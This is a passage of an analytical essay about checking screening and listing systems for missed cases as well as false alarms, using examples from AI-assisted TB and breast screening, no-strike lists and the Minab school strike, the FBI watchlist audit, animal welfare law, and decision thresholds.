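Before the second change, the team checked how many known TB cases a threshold of 32 would have missed. Of 340 people with confirmed TB and scores of 28 or more, seven (2%) had scored below 32. The higher threshold would also have avoided 402 tests. The manufacturer's threshold of 60 would have missed 88 people, or 26%. This was a sensible way to compare thresholds above 28, but it can't show how many people with TB scored below 28. The project's reported recall of 96% to 97% has the same limitation.

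After the change, precision rose, but the number of cases found per 1,000 people fell by 14%, when the calculation had predicted a fall of about 2%. The difference may be due to chance or a change in who came for screening. The team could no longer check, because it had stopped testing most people with scores from 28 to 31.

The staff knew about the gap. One wanted to test people below the threshold who looked ill on the X-ray, but added that "it uses resources, so maybe not". Another was content to wait, because "eventually, if it's TB, the symptom persists".

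A threshold can also go out of date when the manufacturer updates the software. Chen and colleagues describe an update to Lunit, another AI product, that raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. Keeping the old threshold would have raised the false-positive rate from 54% to 77%. A programme would notice that quickly because its laboratory would have more tests than it could handle. If an update lowered the scores instead, fewer people would go for tests, which would look like a saving even though the programme was missing more cases. Chen and colleagues recommend that programmes run a new version alongside the old one before switching, and regularly test a random sample of the people the software clears.

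### When everyone gives a sample

Macpherson, Kik and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*, did test people with clear X-rays. Between 2014 and 2017 they recruited adults in Khayelitsha, South Africa, who lived with someone who had drug-resistant TB, and the analysis covers 483 of them. Staff X-rayed each person and asked for several sputum samples, whatever the X-ray showed. If necessary, people inhaled a salt mist to help them cough. The researchers followed participants for a median of 4.6 years.

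At the start, 23 people had TB. The usual confirming test, Xpert on a single sample coughed up without help, detected TB in seven of them. Among the other 16, the median qXR score was 0.44, so at least half scored below the recommended threshold of 0.5 and would have been cleared.

The confirming test missed as many people with TB as the X-ray reading did. A medical officer considered the X-rays of 14 of the 23 consistent with TB, missing nine, and the routine sputum test confirmed only five of those 14, missing nine more. The confirming step would therefore have made true positives look like false alarms, whereas dgdalisay assumes that it eventually corrects false positives. More than 30% of the people whom the software flagged and the routine test cleared turned out to have TB, either on the extra samples or during the following years.

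Another 38 people received a TB diagnosis during the follow-up, half of them after two years or more. Their AI scores at the start predicted these diagnoses poorly, with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.65. It is hard to say how many of these cases screening should have caught. In *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* (2026), 18 people without symptoms received a diagnosis within five years, and 14 of them had shown signs of active or inactive TB on a much more detailed scan at the start.

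The Khayelitsha study is small and covers people who share a home with a TB patient, whose risk is unusually high, so its figures don't apply to screening in a market square.

### Rescreening negative cervical smears

Some screening systems routinely check their negative results. In a cervical smear, or Pap test, a laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist examines a sample of cells under a microscope for signs of cancer or its precursors. US federal rules require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the smears that cytotechnologists judge negative, with an exemption for some one-person laboratories.

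PathologyOutlines, a reference site, says a second qualified reader examines these slides before the laboratory issues the results, and passes any abnormality to a pathologist. The check can therefore correct a patient's result in time, as well as show how often the first reader makes mistakes. Laboratories also have to count the negatives that turn out to be abnormal on rescreening, according to CAP Today's *Impact of primary HPV testing on cytology lab statistical analysis*.

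The 10% includes slides chosen for risk as well as slides chosen at random. New York State's Clinical Laboratory Evaluation Program (2016) proposed that laboratories choose slides at random from their whole caseload but also include patients at higher risk of cervical cancer. CAP Today reports that the rescreened group usually includes patients who tested positive for a high-risk type of HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers, and that some laboratories rescreen every negative smear from these patients.

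A 10% sample can't catch many of the misses. Suppose a cytotechnologist passes 5,000 smears a year as negative and 25 of them are abnormal. A random tenth will contain about two or three of the 25, and the laboratory will report the other 22 or so as negative. Two or three mistakes are also too few to judge a worker by. A colleague who misses twice as many abnormal smears will have about five in the sample, and in some years the better worker will look worse by chance.

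When a laboratory rescreens a random sample of negative smears, adding slides from high-risk patients catches more missed abnormalities per slide. But it makes the error rate look higher than it is for ordinary patients, unless the laboratory reports the random slides separately. The rescreening isn't blind, because the second reader gets only slides already read as negative. It also can't find abnormal cells that the doctor's brush didn't pick up.

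### Interval cancers

Breast screening programmes measure their misses by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative mammogram but before the woman's next screening appointment. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that the German programme detected about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even though two readers examined each mammogram.

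Interval cancers became especially important when Swedish researchers tested AI in MASAI, the first randomised trial of its kind. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, but only one read the rest, with the software's markings as a guide. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Using AI cut the reading workload by 44%, but the danger was that a lone reader would miss more cancers.

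An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women could show only that detection at screening hadn't fallen, as *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) explains. The interval cancers came later. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert position paper, reports that there were 12% fewer with AI, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, and that recall was 6.7 points higher. It doesn't give the interval cancer rates, but its other figures imply roughly these results:

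| Per 1,000 women screened | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers (implied) | about 1.6 | about 1.8 |

The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. On this evidence, AI support with fewer readings did not raise either kind of error.

It is less clear how many misses AI prevented. Radiologists using it found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced before the next appointment. Radiologists might have found some of them then, and others might never have caused harm. The position paper takes the more favourable view because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes.

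For the same reason, the rise in recall is weaker evidence than it looks. In the trial, recall is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screening-detected and interval cancers, so finding more cancers at screening raises it even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. On the figures above, about two thirds of the 6.7-point rise would have occurred without any fall in interval cancers.

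Checking interval cancers can also reveal where an upgrade hasn't helped. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compared two versions of one product on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. It gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. A test that used only the cancers found at screening would have shown a clear improvement.

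Some interval cancers are not reading errors, because the tumour grew between appointments or didn't show up on the image. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs in 31%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), which used a more detailed type of image, radiologists classed 17% of 46 cases as plain misses and 41% as correctly cleared. The rest had faint signs. These radiologists knew that each woman had developed cancer, which makes a faint sign easier to see. A programme that treated all its interval cancers as reading errors would blame its radiologists for many tumours that nobody could have seen.

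### Testing, rereading and waiting

| Check on people told they are clear | Delay | Main cost | Misses it can't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a sample of them now | Days or weeks | Many tests for each case found | Cases that the confirming test also misses, and people who can't give a sample |
| Reread their slides or images | Hours to weeks | Skilled readers' time | Disease that the slide or image doesn't show, and signs that both readers overlook |
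| Wait for disease to appear | Months or years | Good medical records, and harm to the missed patients | People who move away, die or never get a diagnosis, and slow disease that the next round catches |

For TB, rereading X-rays is the easiest check because it needs no new contact with the patient, but it can miss many cases because their X-rays look normal. In the South African survey, a radiologist judged the X-rays of 19 of the 99 people with confirmed TB to be normal. Studies that use radiologists' readings as the standard have the same problem. M42, a health technology company in Abu Dhabi, says its AI for reporting normal X-rays missed no TB in a study of more than 1 million images, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI algorithm validated for tuberculosis screening*. If the study took radiologists' readings as the truth, a case that both they and the AI missed would count as a correct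 clearance.

Waiting for later diagnoses works best where nearly everyone who falls ill is diagnosed and the programme can look up the result. *Accuracy of an automated system for tuberculosis detection on chest radiographs* (Melendez, Hogeweg and colleagues, 2018) compared AI scores for 38,961 people from a mobile screening programme with 87 officially notified TB cases. In Khayelitsha, health records supplied 21 of the 38 later diagnoses, so without them the researchers would have missed more than half. A programme in a place with poor records would miss even more. Also, a person who develops TB two years after a clear X-ray may have caught it only a month before becoming ill.

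## Lists of protected places and of watched people

Many organisations sort cases once, record the result in a list, and then act on that list for years. Armies list hospitals they must not bomb, police forces list people to stop at the border, and legislators list the animals a welfare law covers. Anyone with the list can look for entries that don't belong by checking it line by line. But finding an omission requires another source of information about what should be on it, because a missing case has no entry to check.

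### What a no-strike list contains

No-strike lists are the Pentagon's lists of protected sites in other countries, such as hospitals, schools, churches and mosques, according to *Clarification*, a short Associated Press (AP) note by Madhani, Frankel and colleagues (2026). *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, which Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024) wrote at the research organisation CNA for the US Department of Defense, gives a fuller account.

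Their history of the list begins with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The list from that war covered hospitals, museums, mosques and schools, as well as hazards such as dams. US forces needed specific approval to attack a listed site, which they might get if, for example, a hospital had lost its legal protection and become a valid military target.

Over time, organisations such as aid agencies told US forces where they were working, either directly or through an intermediary like the United Nations, and the military routinely added the fixed locations to its no-strike list. Pentagon teams that work on reducing civilian harm also help to draw up no-strike lists, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). A large aid agency knows how to report its sites and has good reason to do so, but the staff of a village school probably don't know that the list exists, so the school depends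 on someone in the military noticing it.

Some omissions came from the design of the list. Aid agencies also reported their convoys' movements, but the list could hold only fixed locations, so the military didn't keep this information. An auditor could have visited and confirmed every place on the list without discovering that the convoys were missing.

A site missing from the list keeps its legal status. International humanitarian law still protects an unlisted school that nobody is using for military purposes. The list only helps the people choosing targets know about such sites.

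### Why unlisted sites get less scrutiny

Lewis and colleagues explain how a gap in the records can lead to a mistaken attack. They describe military data links, the networks through which units share the positions and identities of what they detect:

1. Someone reports that a particular person, vehicle or building is a threat.
2. If the shared record already identifies it as civilian or friendly, the report contradicts the record. Someone has to look more closely and resolve the conflict.
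3. If the record doesn't identify it, there is nothing to contradict. The threat report is simply added information.

The same false report therefore gets extra scrutiny in only one of the two cases. Lewis and colleagues don't apply the argument to no-strike lists, but it should hold wherever planners compare proposed targets with such a list. If so, planners scrutinize omissions less than entries.

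Suppose a country has 1,000 schools, of which 900 are on the list. Faulty intelligence identifies 2% of each group as military sites, or 18 listed schools and two unlisted ones. Planners notice the 18 conflicts with the list, investigate, and correct 16 of them. The two unlisted schools cause no conflict, so both remain targets. Unlisted schools are a tenth of the total but account for half of the four remaining mistakes.

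An auditor who reviewed how planners handled the conflicts would find that they had corrected 16 of 18 mistakes, or 89%. The true figure is 16 of 20, or 80%, but the auditor couldn't calculate it because every conflict involves a listed site.

The example also optimistically assumes that faulty intelligence is equally common for listed and unlisted schools. Old maps that lead one office to leave a school off the list may lead another to mistake it for a barracks. If faulty intelligence identified 10% of the unlisted schools as military sites, ten of them would remain targets, compared with two listed ones.

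On a list of protected places, wrong entries are easier to notice than omissions. A commander who is refused permission to attack a listed building has a reason to ask whether the entry is still correct, and may learn that the civilians left months ago. The people inside a building that was left off the list can't complain, because they don't know it was omitted.

Surveillance teams can misidentify people in a similar way. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, two other adults and seven children. Surveillance teams had watched the aid worker and taken him for a member of ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch. Lewis and colleagues note that he had spent several hours at the offices of a US-funded aid organisation and had visited a police station run by the Taliban, who are enemies of ISIS-K. They argue that such assessments draw mainly on intelligence about threats,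 and that adding information about civilian sites would help correct the resulting bias.

Often someone already has the missing information, and it isn't secret. CNA has analysed more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm from two decades of US operations. A frequent cause was that someone knew a detail that would have stopped the attack but hadn't shared it widely enough.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the south-eastern city of Minab. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a continuing US military investigation had found the United States responsible. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most details come from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists.

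The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that it became a school more than a decade before the attack. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that records civilian deaths, has collected other reporting on the site. NPR used satellite images to date the wall between the school and the base to 2013–2016. Reuters found that the school's painted walls were visible from space by 2018, and that the school had posted dozens of photographs of its pupils online.

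The US targeting data still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, calculated the coordinates from outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to the New York Times report that Airwars quotes.

A US official told the Associated Press that an intelligence analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the discovery did not spread far enough among intelligence and military staffs to reach the people who developed targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, gives the year as 2019 and reports that the analyst recorded the change in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Reviewers looked at the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its classification.

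A school on a target list is an over-inclusion, and reviewing the entries is the right way to find such an error. The military's reviews of this entry still missed it. Repeated reviews add little if each reviewer starts from the existing label, consults the same old sources and changes the label only if something looks wrong. A reviewer who had to establish the building's use from recent evidence, without seeing the label, would have had a better chance of finding the error.

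Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* says that commanders also received more general database warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. The alerts were part of the software that the military uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays an earlier CNN report.

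The warnings about age showed where errors were likely, though not which targets were wrong. Most old military bases are probably still military bases, and commanders at the start of a war don't want to take the time to recheck them all. But even a quick look at recent images of each outdated target would have been more useful than another review of the whole list.

Military experts interviewed for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said that human reviewers would normally have checked the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours, and that a site identified as a school would have come off the target list. They were describing usual practice, not what happened in this case.

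Accounts of AI's role differ. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says the military used Anthropic's Claude model within Palantir's Maven Smart System to suggest roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Semafor's sources blame human error for the strike on the school. In a later Bloomberg investigation, relayed by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, alongside flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. These accounts are compatible if people entered and kept the wrong classification and AI then helped turn old records into targets faster than anyone could check them.

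### Was the school on a no-strike list?

The AP's reconstruction and CNN's report on the inquiry describe an error in the targeting data, but neither establishes whether the school was on a no-strike list. It could have been on the list even though the target developers didn't know it was a school, because different people may have maintained the two sets of records.

What the military would need to fix depends on whether the school was on the no-strike list. If it was not, comparing the proposed target with the list would have shown no conflict, as in CNA's account of data links. If it was, either nobody made the comparison or somebody overruled the result.

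Wes Bryant, who worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon from 2024, told the AP that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date. His office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, was updating it but stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply cut the office's staff. NPR reported that the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams were cut by 90%. ProPublica reports that, before the strike, the Trump administration also sidelined a wider plan to reduce civilian deaths. None of this proves that an updated list would have included this school.

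Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026) argues that the legal question doesn't depend on intent. The military has a duty to take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians, and the organisation says the military clearly failed to take them.

### The unpublished inquiry

The US military normally assesses the damage from a strike in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

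A check of whether missiles hit their intended targets can find a missile that missed, but not a target chosen by mistake. If someone enters a school's coordinates and the missile destroys the school, the strike passes the check. In this case, CNN's sources say the first two stages did indicate within a week that the United States was responsible. But by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, and the sources said this was unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

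A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that a separate investigation led by an officer from outside Central Command was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed a more thorough and independent inquiry. CNN's other sources said the military could have done both. The investigator submitted findings to Central Command in April. The official said the later delay occurred because the case needed further examination, as the failures went back years and involved several layers of potential mistakes.

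*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, Reuters, 13 July 2026) reports that members of Congress were calling for the findings to be published. In September, Erfan still described the review as unreleased. By contrast, the Defense Department accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul strike and gave details in less than a month, as the AP points out.

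President Trump told reporters around the end of June that he didn't think the United States had carried out the attack, but later told Fox News that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have caused it.

The death toll varies by source. Reuters (2026) quoted Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave an early total without naming its source.

| Source | Total killed | Children killed |
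|---|---|---|
| Airwars, victims identified by name | At least 157 | 123 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, quoted by Airwars | 156, including a foetus | 120 students |
| Iranian state media, quoted by CNN | 182 | 168 |
| Iran's ambassador, quoted by Reuters | Not given | 150 students |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | At least 175 | "Scores" |

The state media figure may reflect a misunderstanding. The AP reports that state media gave 168 as the total number of people killed, and the prosecutor also treated 168 as the earlier total when he reduced it to 156 in April.

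A list of the dead can also leave people out or wrongly include them, and Airwars deals with both errors by publishing a range. It adds a name from an official list to its minimum only if an independent source confirms the death, and counts doubtful cases towards its maximum. The AP gives the range as 157 to 168. Airwars' page still contains a lower minimum of 152, including 117 children, from its comparison with the prosecutor's list.

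### Kunduz, where the hospital was on the list

The US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015 was a different kind of failure, because the hospital was on the no-strike list. Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, had given US forces the building's coordinates, most recently a few days earlier. It counted 42 dead.

US Central Command's investigation, released in 2016, explained why the hospital's entry on the no-strike list didn't protect it. The crew of an AC-130 gunship took off early to help troops they believed were in combat, without a normal briefing or the list. An equipment failure during the flight then cut off the electronic messages through which they could have received it. They were looking for a government compound that the Taliban had reportedly seized. When the coordinates they had been given led them to an open field, they chose the hospital,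 a large building nearby that seemed to match the compound's description.

The list could still have prevented the attack. About a minute before firing, the crew sent their headquarters the coordinates of the building. Headquarters had the no-strike list but didn't notice that the coordinates matched an entry.

An audit of the list before the attack would have found nothing wrong with the hospital's entry. To find the weakness, an auditor would have had to follow or rehearse a mission and see whether the list reached the people who needed it. A useful test would be to submit a listed site's coordinates as a proposed target and record whether anyone objected, how long the objection took, and whether the system still worked when the aircraft lost its data connection.

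### Omissions, stale entries and unused lists

These cases involve three failures that call for different checks:

| Failure | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody entered the site | Aid convoys, which the no-strike list could not hold | Comparing the list with sources that its compilers didn't use |
| The entry was once right but is now out of date | The Minab school, still classified as part of a base | Checking old entries against recent evidence |
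| The list was right but the people deciding didn't use it | The Kunduz hospital | Following real or rehearsed decisions from start to finish |

An auditor who only reads the entries can find out-of-date ones but not the other two failures. Even then, the auditor needs to check the right list. If the Minab school was missing from the no-strike list, an auditor could have read every entry on that list without finding the mistake, but might have found it by checking the target list against recent satellite images.

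In Minab, as in Kunduz, correct information didn't reach the people who needed it. The analyst noted the change in 2019, but in a tool that target developers didn't use. Reminding analysts to report changes wouldn't have helped, because this analyst had already done so. The military needed to connect that tool to the system target developers used, and to make someone responsible for acting on what the analyst had found.

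A list can fail in more than one way at once, so fixing one failure may not prevent the next mistake. A no-strike list can protect a school in Iran only if the school is on it and the crew has it, so adding every school would not help if a crew took off without the list.

### A watchlist audit that looked for both errors

The US terrorist watchlist lists people the government knows or suspects to be involved in terrorism. Border officers, police and others check names against it. People wrongly listed may face repeated questioning or miss flights, and they can ask the government to review their case. Nobody asks to be added, so these requests can reveal names that should be removed but not names that are missing.

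In 2009, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General looked for both in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices*. FBI policy required agents to nominate the subjects of terrorism investigations, keep their records up to date, and have them removed when a case closed and there was no longer a reason to list them. The auditors therefore compared the watchlist with the FBI's case files:

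| What the auditors checked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Whether the FBI had nominated the subjects of its investigations | In 32 of 216 investigations (15%), it had failed to nominate someone, 35 people in all |
| Whether it had made nominations on time | 78% of the initial nominations reviewed were late |
| Whether it had updated records after learning new identifying details | It had failed to do so in 67% of the cases that needed a change |
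| Whether it had removed people after closing their cases | It had failed to do so in 8% of the closed cases reviewed |
| Whether it had made removals on time | Removals were late in 72% of the closed cases reviewed |

The auditors could find the 35 missing people because they started from the investigations and not from the watchlist.

They also looked at a much larger set of records already on the list. Of 68,669 identities that came from the FBI, about 35%, or 24,000, were linked to cases whose classifications were outdated or unrelated to terrorism. That figure, which attracted a lot of attention, shows how many entries the FBI needed to review. It isn't a count of innocent people, because a person can have an out-of-date case number and still belong on the list.

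The 15% and the 8% don't show which error was more common, because one is a share of investigations and the other a share of closed cases.

Checking for both errors also affected which remedies made sense for the FBI. If the auditors had reported only the out-of-date records, the obvious remedy would have been to remove people more readily, which could have left more people missing from the list. Reporting only the missing people would have favored adding people more readily, which could have left more out-of-date records on it. But much of both errors came from late or missing paperwork, so the FBI could reduce both by processing nominations, updates and removals promptly.

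Because they sampled FBI files, the auditors could find only missing people whom the FBI had investigated. In December 2009, seven months after the report came out, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him, and his name was in a broader intelligence database, but no agency had put him on the watchlist. He wasn't the subject of an FBI investigation that the auditors could have sampled. To estimate how many such people are missing, auditors need to measure the overlap between several independent sources.

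The father's warning, like the analyst's note about Minab, was in the government's records but not in the list officials used to make decisions.

### Which animals a welfare law covers

Lists in legislation can be incomplete too. When the UK government introduced its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill in May 2021, the bill covered only vertebrates, which left out cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and decapods, such as crabs and lobsters. The bill would create a committee to examine whether government policies took proper account of animals' welfare, but the committee's remit would not include animals outside the bill's definition.

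The government had commissioned a team at the London School of Economics to examine the evidence about these two groups. The team's report, *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn, Schnell and colleagues, 2021), drew on more than 300 scientific studies. The team defined sentience as the capacity to have feelings, such as pain or pleasure.

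They used eight criteria. Some concern the nervous system, such as whether an animal has receptors that respond to harmful stimuli and brain regions that combine information from different senses. Others concern behaviour, such as whether an injured animal tends its wound, seeks out a painkiller, or accepts some risk of harm in return for a large enough reward. No single criterion proves sentience, so the team counted how many a group met with high or very high confidence. Meeting seven or eight counted as very strong evidence of sentience, and meeting five or six as strong evidence.

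Octopuses had the highest level of evidence and true crabs the next highest. The evidence was thinner for other groups, often because few scientists had studied them. The team didn't treat an untested criterion as a failed one, which would have been the same mistake as recording untested patients as healthy. They recommended that UK animal welfare law cover all cephalopods and all decapods, and the government amended the bill, which became law in 2022.

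Including the less-studied species meant choosing to risk listing some animals that can't feel pain. Requiring good evidence on each species first would have left out any sentient animal that nobody had studied yet.

The review examined only animals that the bill had omitted, though the evidence could have led the team to recommend leaving a group out. It didn't apply the eight criteria to vertebrates to see whether every kind of fish belonged on the list. It therefore checked only for omissions, whereas the watchlist audit also examined existing entries.

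The Act makes omissions easier to correct than mistaken inclusions. Ministers can extend the definition to other invertebrates by regulation, but they cannot remove a group that way.

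## Whether unequal costs justify checking one side

Looking only for omissions from the animal welfare bill is easy to defend. Protecting a crab that feels nothing wastes a little effort, while leaving out one that feels pain could allow a great deal of suffering. The same reasoning can support other one-directional audits. If one error does far more harm than the other, an auditor with a small budget should look for that one. Looking for the other may also mean examining cases that nobody suspects, which costs money and intrudes on innocent people.

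### Blackstone and the precautionary principle

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". He considered false positives (convicting the innocent) much worse than misses (letting the guilty escape). Volokh (1997) recounts in *n Guilty Men* that other writers chose different numbers. The judge Matthew Hale set the number at five, Benjamin Franklin at 100, and the medieval philosopher Maimonides at 1,000 for executions. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, complained that writers kept raising the number, and that the logical end was to punish nobody.

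Environmental regulators often make the opposite argument. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration*, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In this case, restricting something amounts to flagging it, and the worse error is to miss a hazard by failing to restrict it in time.

The European Environment Agency's first report on such hazards, in 2001, covered only misses. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones. In the second report, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 alleged examples and accepted only four. One was the US response to swine flu in 1976, which itself caused some deaths. They concluded that false positives are rare compared with misses.

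That conclusion depends partly on their definition. They counted a false positive only if there was high confidence that the activity didn't pose the suspected risk, and in about a third of the 88 cases the evidence was still unsettled. If all of those turned out to be harmless activities that regulators had restricted, the number of false positives would be about 33. The cases also came from critics' lists, not from a sample of regulatory decisions, so they can't show how often regulators make either mistake.

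### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a case is harmful with probability p. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and assume correct decisions cost nothing.

- Flagging the case is a mistake if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
- Passing the case is a mistake if it is harmful, so the expected cost is p × C_FN.

The general rule, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out for automated classifiers, is to choose the decision with the lower expected cost. The system should therefore flag the case when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to

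p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, a system should flag any case whose probability of being harmful is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. It will then flag many cases that are probably harmless.

| Relative cost | Flag when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| A miss costs 20 times as much | 4.8% |
| A miss costs 5 times as much | 16.7% |
| Both cost the same | 50% |
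| A false positive costs 10 times as much | 90.9% |
| A false positive costs 20 times as much | 95.2% |

The second row matches an example in *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide for the software library scikit-learn, in which treating a bad credit risk as a good one costs five times as much as the reverse. The fourth row is Blackstone's ratio, if we read that ratio as a statement about costs.

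### Why the threshold doesn't reveal the errors

Many lawyers have taken Blackstone to mean that jurors should convict only if they are at least 91% sure, and that courts would then free about ten guilty people for each innocent person they convict. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) explains that the second belief is wrong, because the same threshold can produce any ratio of errors, depending on how well juries distinguish guilty from innocent defendants and how many defendants are guilty.

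Here are two made-up courts that each try 1,000 people and follow the 91% rule perfectly:

| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 900 people, each 95% likely to be guilty | 500 people, each 99% likely to be guilty |
| Acquitted | 100 people, each 5% likely to be guilty | 500 people, each 80% likely to be guilty |
| Innocent people convicted | 45 | 5 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 5 | 400 |

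Court A convicts nine innocent people for every guilty person it frees, while Court B frees 80 guilty people for every innocent person it convicts. Someone who knew only the courts' shared standard of proof and the values behind it couldn't tell which court was which.

The rule also assumes the probabilities are right. Suppose a filter gives a group of messages a 3% chance of being harmful when half of them are. With a threshold of 4.8%, the filter passes them all, and an auditor who reads only flagged messages will never find the mistake. SLDS LMU's *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of university lecture slides, gives a credit-scoring example in which the threshold with the lowest cost on real data was far from the one given by the formula. The slides suggest trying different thresholds on cases with known outcomes and adding up the costs, which requires counting both kinds of error at each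 threshold.

### Costs in the million-message example

The filter that scanned a million messages made 200 false positives and either 200 or 20,000 misses. These are the total costs if the cheaper error costs one unit:

| | 200 misses | 20,000 misses |
|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 20 times as much | 200 + 4,000 = 4,200 | 200 + 400,000 = 400,200 |
| A false positive costs 20 times as much | 4,000 + 200 = 4,200 | 4,000 + 20,000 = 24,000 |

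An auditor who thinks misses are worse needs to count them, but the second row shows that misses can also matter to someone who cares far more about wrongful blocks. There, 20,000 misses account for five sixths of the total cost, although each one adds little. Misses cost more in total than wrongful blocks once they exceed 4,000, which is only 0.4% of the passed messages.

Some of those misses could be worth preventing even at this ratio. Suppose 5,000 of the passed messages follow one template and 4,900 of them are scams. Blocking the template would prevent 4,900 units of harm and cause 2,000 through 100 added false positives, a net reduction of 2,900. But the operator would know about the template only if someone had looked at passed messages.

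People also disagree about how much worse one error is than the other. *Error Aversions and Due Process* reports that in several national surveys, most Americans considered false convictions and false acquittals equally harmful, and a sizeable minority thought false acquittals did more harm to society. An auditor who publishes only the count of the error that seems worse imposes that judgment on readers, who could weigh the errors themselves if they had both counts.

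### Courts that review mainly convictions

US criminal courts review verdicts mostly in one direction. A convicted defendant can appeal, but prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal, because the Constitution forbids trying a person twice for the same offence. In *The Justice System in Jeopardy*, Steinglass draws on work by the law professor Kate Stith to describe two side effects of this imbalance.

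Trial judges have a reason to decide close questions in the defendant's favour, since a higher court can reverse them only if the defendant is convicted. Appeal judges see a skewed sample, because defendants appeal over doubtful confessions but rarely over clearly voluntary ones. They may then start to treat the least voluntary confessions they see as involuntary. The law then shifts towards defendants, with no appeals from prosecutors to reverse the shift. This argument is about incentives and doesn't measure the shift, but the point about trial judges closely resembles Prendergast's account of officials who give in to applicants.

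The philosopher Laudan (2006), in *Double Jeopardy and False Acquittals*, says the asymmetry is probably the largest source of avoidable error in the judicial system. That may be too strong, because the asymmetry is only partial. *Government Appeals in Criminal Cases* (2008) points out that since 1971, federal prosecutors have been able to challenge a wide range of trial rulings.

One-way review may not help the people it is meant to protect. Khanna (2001), in *How Does Double Jeopardy Help Defendants?*, argues that prosecutors who get only one chance may spend more on the trial, which could sometimes make a false conviction more likely. He expects the effects to be small. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) objects that defenders of Blackstone's principle compare the harm from errors in individual cases and ignore how the principle changes the whole system.

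There are good reasons not to retry acquitted people, including the expense and anxiety of a second trial, but a researcher could, without reopening any cases, review a sample of acquittals to learn how often courts wrongly acquit. Unequal costs are a reason to put more effort into finding the costlier error, not to ignore the other. *Adjudication Error, Finality, and Asymmetry in the Criminal Law* similarly argues that courts should try to correct both errors while giving some priority to wrongful convictions.

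### When a one-sided check is enough

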